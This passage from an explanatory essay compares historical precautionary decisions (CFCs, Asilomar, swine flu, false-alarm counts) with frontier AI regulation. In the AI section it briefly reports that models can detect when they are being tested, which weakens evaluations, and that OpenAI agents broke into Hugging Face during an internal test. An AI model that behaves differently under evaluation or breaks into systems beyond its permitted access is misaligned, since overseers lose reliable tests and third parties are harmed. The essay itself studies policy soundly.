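The industry changed its position in stages. In 1986 its American lobby accepted international limits on growth, and DuPont backed them. The companies had reason to fear that the United States would otherwise restrict CFCs on its own and leave the market to foreign rivals, and DuPont could hope to sell the substitutes. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. They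 signed it before an Antarctic expedition announced its evidence that chlorine was causing the ozone hole. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a new scientific review, the company said it would stop producing CFCs altogether. Amendments to the protocol eventually required a complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996.

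### The world without the Montreal Protocol

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. Their computer model let chemistry, sunlight and air movement affect one another. In the simulation, average global ozone fell 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. The Antarctic hole lasted all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053 and then collapsed to almost nothing within five years. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, where most Americans and Europeans live.

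The result depends a lot on the growth rate. At 3% a year, production in 2065 would be about ten times that of 1987 (1.03^78), while at 1% it would be only a little more than double. Still, 3% is a reasonable assumption, because CFC production had grown much faster than that before 1974.

The assumption that nobody would have acted before 2065 is much harder to believe. People would have noticed a hole that never closed, and some government would surely have restricted CFCs by the time a sixth of the ozone had gone. So the simulation shows how large the danger was, but not how much harm the world avoided by acting in 1987 instead of, say, 2000. Delay would still have done lasting harm, because CFC-12, one of the most widely used CFCs, stays in the air for about a century on average. More than a third of what manufacturers released in any extra year would remain there a hundred years later.

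The early warning of 1974 deserves only part of the credit. The ban on sprays slowed the growth of CFCs but could not have saved the ozone layer, because other uses and countries soon made up much of the difference. The warning's larger benefit was probably the research that followed it. When the hole appeared, scientists had been studying chlorine in the stratosphere for eleven years and needed only about two more to identify the cause. Without that work, governments might have spent the late 1980s arguing about whether the hole was natural. Even people who had worked on the problem did not expect the treaty to succeed as it did. Richard Stolarski, who co-wrote the 2009 study, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had been "pretty naive about the politics".

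### Biologists stop their own experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s, researchers found enzymes that cut DNA so that the loose ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. They could put the combined molecule into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters.

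Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory, described the plan at a summer course in June 1971. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg to object. Berg was not convinced at first, but he asked other colleagues and postponed the experiment when several shared Pollack's worry. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes these events. Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during much of the controversy.

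By 1973 better methods had made such experiments far easier. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: those that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that joined the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but everyone seems to have complied, including people who thought it unnecessary, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study by the researcher who later led the AI Impacts surveys.

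About 150 biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They argued for three days. On the last evening, a law professor explained how an injured worker might sue them, which strongly encouraged them to reach an agreement. The next morning they voted to resume the work under safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the letter calling for the pause seven months earlier.

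An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, graded from P1 to P4, or weakened bacteria meant to die outside the laboratory. The guidelines ruled out a few experiments. Because most American biologists depended on NIH money, the guidelines were close to law for universities, though they did not bind private companies.

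### A city council takes an interest

The people of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had no part in the decision at Asilomar. In 1976 a local newspaper reported that Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings. He asked whether such work belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and pointed out that the sewers overflowed into the river. In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium and later extended it by three more, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

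Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) describes this as a halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city. *Current Opinion* (1976), written at the time by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, says it covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories. The group is probably right, since it was complaining that the rest of the work would continue.

The council also appointed a review board of residents, none of whom did scientific research. After months of study, the board recommended letting the work continue under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council adopted the board's recommendations in February 1977 and rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. The ordinance forbade P4 work, set up a city biohazards committee and required laboratories to train their staff. David Baltimore,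 an MIT biologist who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that the ordinance blocked experiments the NIH allowed.

By then, experts were becoming less worried. At a meeting in Falmouth in 1977, they concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978, and the rules now restrict little of this research.

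### Did Asilomar prevent anything?

Admirers of the Asilomar conference think it made research safer and increased trust in scientists. In a 2008 essay, Berg stressed that scientists had raised the alarm themselves, before politicians, religious groups or journalists. He thought this openness earned researchers trust they would have lost if someone else had exposed the risks. The rules also made laboratories safer in general. Many molecular biologists had come from physics or chemistry and knew little about handling germs. In the 1960s, laboratory workers still moved virus cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with only a cotton plug to protect the mouth.

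Strict local rules may even have helped the industry that grew out of this research. In 1980 Biogen, a young biotechnology company, chose Cambridge despite its tougher regulations. Its managers wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, and according to an internal document, the battle had already been fought in Cambridge, while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, had to abandon a site in Somerville, which had no rules, after residents objected. Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world, and 90 communities there had their own regulations by 2024. Scheffler thinks the rules helped anchor the industry. But the universities were surely the main attraction, and the industry also grew quickly in California, where firms moved to avoid regulation.

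Critics reply that the danger was tiny and that the wrong people judged it. Nobody has found a new disease caused by this research. During the conference, Science for the People sent an open letter saying that such decisions "must not be made without public participation", but the participants did not formally discuss it. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Nearly everyone voting stood to benefit from the research, and Berg, Watson and others noticed that people tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Money was already involved, since Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

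The pause was defensible even though no harm occurred, because it delayed a limited set of experiments for only seven months at a time when nobody could rule out a serious accident. But the absence of harm also makes Asilomar poor evidence that scientists can control a real danger by themselves. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had thought. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month under ordinary conditions, and precautions that halve the rate. If the organism gives people a stomach ache, the precautions halve the problem, but if it would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

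The criticism about the public is stronger. Scientists feared that outsiders would shut down the research, but the Cambridge board heard evidence for months and let the work continue. Its stricter rules inconvenienced some biologists but also settled the question locally, which the agreement among scientists had not done.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

People who want restraint in AI often cite Asilomar. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* described cautious AI scientists who hoped to write similar guidelines for their own field. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* argues that Berg and his colleagues faced much the same dilemmas as AI researchers. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where they agreed on 23 principles, including cooperation to avoid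 cutting corners on safety. But no organisation like the NIH made the principles a condition of funding, and companies kept racing.

Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, to find out whether Asilomar was a fair comparison. She saw two large differences. Many of the most respected biologists led the call for caution, but AI researchers rarely did. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, while people worried about AI were preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away. Both differences have shrunk a great deal since 2015. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now lead the warnings, and some insiders expect the dangers within a few years.

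Other conditions that helped in the earlier cases are weaker for AI or missing.

| Condition | Thalidomide in the US | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An institution able to say no | The FDA | Environmental regulators, then a treaty | The NIH, through its grants | None before release |
| Few producers | One applicant | A few large companies | Many laboratories in a small field | A few companies |
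| Available substitutes | Other sedatives | Easy for sprays, harder for refrigerators | Safer bacteria | Disputed |
| Measurable harm | Only after births abroad | Ozone loss, from 1985 | None found | Some incidents, but not the worst risks |
| Limited commercial investment | No US sales yet | No | Mostly, until about 1976 | No |

The only condition that all the earlier cases share is an institution that could say no, and frontier AI in the United States lacks one. Gary Marcus's proposal for a review before release would create one, but Sam Altman now objects that it would make the United States lose its lead. Approval would also be harder to design for AI than for drugs. The FDA can ask whether a sleeping pill is safe for people who cannot sleep, while a general-purpose model has no such limited use to test. But Kelsey's main question, whether the company's evidence was good enough, would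 still make sense.

Opinions differ more about the effect of commerce. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today, because the field was small then and commercial pressure was weaker. Berg thought the prospect of profits ended political interest in banning the research. Genentech, the first famous biotechnology company, appeared in 1976, so the biologists made their rules just before investors had much to lose. Grace replies that companies later followed the guidelines more carefully than most universities did, although nothing obliged the companies to. Yi's history gives her some support, because a university laboratory broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

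The CFC case is the best answer to Rees, because a large industry did eventually accept a ban. DuPont wanted limits that would also bind its foreign competitors, and Altman and Dario Amodei say they want the same for AI. But CFCs made up only a few per cent of DuPont's sales, and the company could sell a replacement. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except their models. The single-task models that Margaret Mitchell prefers might serve many customers as well as spray-can substitutes did, but they would not satisfy a company whose aim is superintelligence.

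AI's dangers also can't be measured the way the ozone layer can. Anyone with the right instruments can check the ozone layer, and even cheating can be detected. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The available tests of AI are less reliable when models can detect that they are being tested. Official assessments can also mislead, as the ozone forecasts did when they were at their most reassuring just before the hole was discovered.

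Requiring approval before release would also leave a gap like the one that let Merrell hand out its samples. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a regulator's power to keep models off the market could not have prevented the break-in. Amodei's November proposal goes further than the FDA model here, because it would also let the government block risky training.

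## How often are early warnings wrong, and what does caution cost?

The people who restricted thalidomide and CFCs early look wise because both turned out to be dangerous, but officials have also acted on warnings that proved wrong. A false alarm is a warning that leads officials to restrict something that later proves harmless, or much less harmful than they feared. In the largest count of false alarms, only four of 88 suspected cases qualified. That count doesn't measure how often warnings in general are wrong, and it leaves out some of the caution that may have done the most harm.

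### Eighty-eight suspected false alarms

The count comes from *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*. The agency's first volume, which included the history of asbestos, covered only warnings that people had failed to act on. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

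For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of works, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which attributes many scares to a fear of synthetic chemicals.

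A case had to meet two conditions to count as a false alarm. A regulator must have taken binding action, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected danger did not exist. To judge the evidence, Hansen and Tickner first consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then those of national agencies, and then journal articles if there was nothing else. Adding up the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

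| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one danger would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
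| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin is a sweetener that gives rats bladder cancer, and from 1977 US law required a warning label on it. Scientists now generally agree that it does not have the same effect in people. Another false alarm concerned food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation. The FDA withdrew its approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It approved no more irradiated foods until the 1980s. The other two false alarms led to preparations for disease rather than restrictions on a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture planned for extra corn because it expected a plant disease to ruin the harvest again, but the disease came back in a much milder form. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate everyone against a flu pandemic that never arrived.

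### What the count leaves out

Four of the 88 cases (4.5%) were false alarms, but most of the other 84 do not show that a warning was right. Among the 28 real dangers and four false alarms alone, one case in eight was a false alarm. If all 32 undecided dangers turned out not to exist, 36 of 64 cases would be false alarms, or 56%.

The list came largely from people who thought regulation had gone too far, so it should contain more than its share of false alarms. Finding few confirmed ones is therefore stronger evidence that false alarms are rare. But critics mostly write about famous disputes, and they would probably miss a useful chemical that a regulator blocked without controversy.

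Hansen and Tickner had published the count earlier, with Krayer von Krauss, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that their criteria could class even a nonexistent danger as "real". For instance, they had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and accepted the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin was harming them. The final list does contain some odd verdicts, but the mistakes do not all favour precaution. It classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though the FDA regards it as generally safe. It also classes mad cow disease as undecided, though most scientists blame it for a fatal brain disease in people.

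The authors do favour it. They conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", and argue that even a mistaken restriction may be worthwhile if it stimulates innovation. Almost any restriction would pass that test, because it will lead somebody to invent a substitute.

The rule that a regulator must have acted also leaves out harm that a warning causes by itself. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, although large studies found no link. The case does not count under the rule because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. The rule would also exclude GPT-2, because OpenAI delayed its release without any regulator telling it to.

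A more basic limit is that these regulators seldom acted on weak evidence. Hansen and Tickner point out that slow procedures, courts and cost-benefit rules make it hard to do so, especially in the United States. Such a system is likely to produce few false alarms, and the count cannot show how many there would be if regulators acted sooner, as Hansen and Tickner want them to.

### The pandemic that did not come

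In January 1976, twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one died after a forced march. Laboratories found a flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits, and people under 50 had no antibodies against it.

Expert advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC) met on 10 March. *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of the 1978 history of the affair by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, reports that most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20% but did not argue about those numbers at the meeting. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then told his superiors that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and that they had to decide within two weeks, because vaccine makers needed to secure eggs. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for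 $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

The deadline applied to making the vaccine but not to injecting it. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage, because an injection takes two weeks to give protection and flu can spread through a city in that time. The 1957 pandemic supported their concern, since doctors had given only about a quarter of the vaccine before the massive outbreaks began.

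The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). No second outbreak came, but doctors began reporting cases in vaccinated people of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) describes a nationwide search that found 1,098 patients, 532 of them recently vaccinated. The researchers estimated that the vaccine caused just under one extra case per 100,000 injections, or about 400 in total. The CDC's *Guillain-Barre Syndrome* (1976) reported six deaths among the first 99 vaccinated patients. If the same proportion of the 400 died, the vaccine killed about 25 people. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed,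 and compensation and legal costs probably came to about $100 million.

Hansen and Tickner accept this as a false alarm but doubt that the original decision was wrong, and a rough calculation supports them. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of the syndrome and perhaps 120 deaths. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. If there was a 2% chance of another like it, and vaccination would have prevented half the deaths, the programme would have saved 330 lives on average. The half is a guess, and nobody knew about the risk of the syndrome in March, but 2% is the bottom of the advisers' range.

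The decision to keep going is harder to defend. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four had minor symptoms. Tests on monkeys also suggested a mild disease. Officials reviewed the programme that summer but did not make it depend on a second outbreak. Sencer and Millar still argue that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than underreacting. Sencer lost his job over the programme and had good reason to defend it, but he and Millar also concede that the decision to start injections on the strength of Fort Dix alone deserves "serious question and debate".

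### Medicines that arrive late

A drug regulator can approve a bad drug or keep a good one off the market, and demanding stronger evidence makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Victims of the first mistake can be identified, but when someone dies of an illness that an unapproved drug would have cured, the family usually never finds out.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the benefits and harms of the 1962 US law that made companies prove their drugs worked. The number of new kinds of drug introduced each year fell from an average of 42 in 1951–1962 to 16 in 1963–1970. Peltzman compared the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs with the value of the useful drugs they did not get, and found the loss much larger than the saving. He estimated that, overall, the law did as much harm as a 5% to 10% tax on drug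 purchases.

This does not mean that Frances Kelsey was wrong to hold up thalidomide, because she relied on the older safety rule, not on the requirement that Peltzman examined. His comparison of the years before and after the law also has weaknesses. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more careful even if Congress had done nothing. It is less likely that chemists were running out of ideas, because the number of new drugs fell abruptly, from 44 a year in 1959–1962 to 17 a year in the next four years. Also, what people pay for a drug is a poor guide to its value if they cannot tell whether it works, which was the reason for the law. Peltzman used expert evaluations of drugs as well as sales to get around this.

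An essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave such studies, though it acknowledges that the right balance depends on values that are hard to quantify.

Delay does the most harm when many people are dying of something the product would prevent. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Delaying a new sleeping pill does very little harm when others are already on sale.

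### Reactors that nobody built

Critics of precaution often cite nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and for decades afterwards US utilities ordered no new reactors. One critic, Graham, argues that this left the country deeply dependent on fossil fuels.

Hansen and Tickner reply that the industry was already in trouble. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine, and they ordered only 11 more between 1975 and 1978. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. The accident therefore cannot explain most of the decline. Caution may still explain part of it, since stricter safety rules probably helped make reactors so expensive to build.

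Hansen and Tickner also say that critics define the risk of nuclear power too narrowly because they ignore radioactive waste. But in their own discussion, Hansen and Tickner do not weigh the smoke from the coal that utilities burned instead, even though their list of real dangers includes air pollution and acid rain.

Officials in the 1970s had little evidence for judging the risk of a nuclear accident. A 1975 government study put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year that a reactor runs. With 100 reactors, that means anywhere from one such accident every two and a half years to one every 250 years. The first rate would alarm almost anyone, while the second would make nuclear power look much safer than coal.

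Germany is a clearer example of caution doing harm, because the reactors it closed were already running, so construction costs were no longer a reason to give them up. The government ordered the closures after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, and the last reactors shut in April 2023. Where coal replaced the lost electricity, Germans exchanged a small chance of a serious accident for pollution that kills some people every year. Even where wind power replaced a reactor, it could have replaced a coal plant instead. The closures may also have prevented an accident, but nobody can observe one that didn't happen.

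### The year 2000 problem

It can be hard to tell whether a large effort prevented a disaster or was never needed. Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, companies and governments around the world checked and repaired their systems, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated.

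Engineers could confirm the Y2K fault by setting a computer's clock forward, so the dispute was about how far the failures would spread. Some countries and many small firms did much less to prepare and also had little trouble, which suggests that part of the money spent on preparation was wasted. However, these countries and firms often depended less on old computers, or used software that others had already repaired, and they could fix minor faults afterwards.

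The best evidence of whether the year 2000 work was needed is what engineers found before making repairs. If a bank's test system miscalculated interest for January 2000, the bank needed the repair. A factory that checked every machine and found nothing wrong would have been fine without the check. The year 2000 effort included both kinds of case, so a single verdict on all of it would be misleading.

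### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

People remember warnings mainly when they come true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts give 1,000 warnings and 100 are right. If people remember 80% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, they will remember 80 correct warnings and 45 wrong ones. Warnings will then seem to be right 64% of the time, though only 10% were.

Successful prevention distorts the record in the opposite direction. If governments act on half of the 100 correct warnings and prevent the harm completely, many people will count those 50 warnings as false alarms because the harm never appeared. Hansen and Tickner avoid this mistake by asking whether science later found a danger, not whether anyone was hurt. But that test doesn't work where the science is unsettled, as in 32 of their cases. For the same reasons, nobody can work out how often caution is worthwhile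 by comparing leaded petrol and asbestos with thalidomide and CFCs.

A fairer method is to start from a list that somebody drew up before it was clear which warnings were right. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur did roughly that. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had collected by 1977, and judged them with a generation of hindsight. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42%) were not. This share is much higher than 4.5%, partly because Mazur counted warnings whether or not a regulator acted on them. His list includes only warnings that made the news, and even if it were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

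Mazur found that warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true. Legislators therefore have a reason to ask where a warning came from, but the source is only a rough guide. For example, Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, was a writer and did not work at a research institution.

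### When is caution worth its cost?

A legislator can decide sensibly without knowing how often warnings are right in general. The comparison of expected costs that applied to leaded petrol works here too, with one addition: acting often averts only a share *e* of the loss. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of acting, then acting pays when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

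Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 1,000, and acting would avert half of that loss. Acting is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25. A government that acted on many such warnings would be wrong about 19 times out of 20, but it would still avert more in losses than it spent, on average, as long as each precaution cost less than 25. A high rate of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that a policy is too cautious.

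The calculation has to include all the harm that acting does, not only the money spent. Mazur notes that false alarms frighten people needlessly and make regulators less credible when the next danger comes. The result also depends on how accurate the estimate of *p* is. The same precaution is worth 5 if *p* is 1% and 50 if it is 10%.

The 1976 vaccination plan was a close call by this test. The 1968 pandemic had cost the US economy $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination would have averted half of such a loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. If officials had foreseen the lawsuits and counted another $100 million, the threshold would have been about 12%. Both figures are within the range that the advisers had in mind but did not discuss.

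**Irreversible losses** make caution worth more. If people can repair the damage after a year, *L* is 1,000. If the same loss recurs every year forever, *L* is 1,000 / 0.04 = 25,000 at a discount rate of 4% a year, and the same precaution is worth up to 625. The formula is hard to apply to human extinction, because a large enough *L* would justify almost any sacrifice to avoid even a minuscule risk, and few people accept that. Precautions can also be hard to reverse. The FDA took about 15 years to start approving irradiated foods again, although Hansen and Tickner think people can catch over-regulation quickly.

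**Delayed benefits** make caution worth less. Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden fault that would kill 100,000 people before doctors noticed. An extra year of trials that would catch half of such faults would save 2,500 lives on average, but the delay would lose 10,000. A three-month trial that caught as many faults would save as many lives as it lost. If the drug were a sleeping pill that saved nobody, the full year would clearly be worthwhile.

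**The chance to learn** can make waiting better, even when acting at once passes the test. In the first example, if the precaution costs 20, acting now is worth 25 − 20 = 5. Officials could instead spend 2 on a study that will show for certain whether the danger is real, and act only if it is. They then have a 5% chance of gaining 500 − 20 = 480, which is worth 24, or 22 after paying for the study.

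But a technology may become entrenched while officials wait, as Collingridge warned. If acting later would avert only 10% of the loss, waiting is worth 0.05 × (100 − 20) − 2 = 2, and acting now is better. The two options are equally good if acting later would avert 16% of the loss.

The study also has to be good enough to change the decision. The 1925 study of drivers who used leaded petrol had about one chance in eight of detecting a poison that harmed one man in a thousand. If a study that weak finds no harm, officials should lower their estimate of the chance that the danger is real only from 5% to 4.4%. The precaution would then be worth 22 and cost 20, so they should still take it.

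Sometimes officials can pay for preparations early and wait until they know more before using them. In *Reflections*, their chapter on the lessons of 1976, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have separated making the vaccine from using it. The government could have announced in advance that injections would begin after a second outbreak of a given size. Vaccine accounted for about $100 million of the planned $134 million, so storing it would have saved little of the budget. But since no second outbreak came, nobody would have been injected, and the vaccine would have caused no nerve damage or resulting lawsuits. Some state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have organised and completed the vaccinations within two months, but in a real pandemic that might have been too slow for people in the first cities the virus reached.
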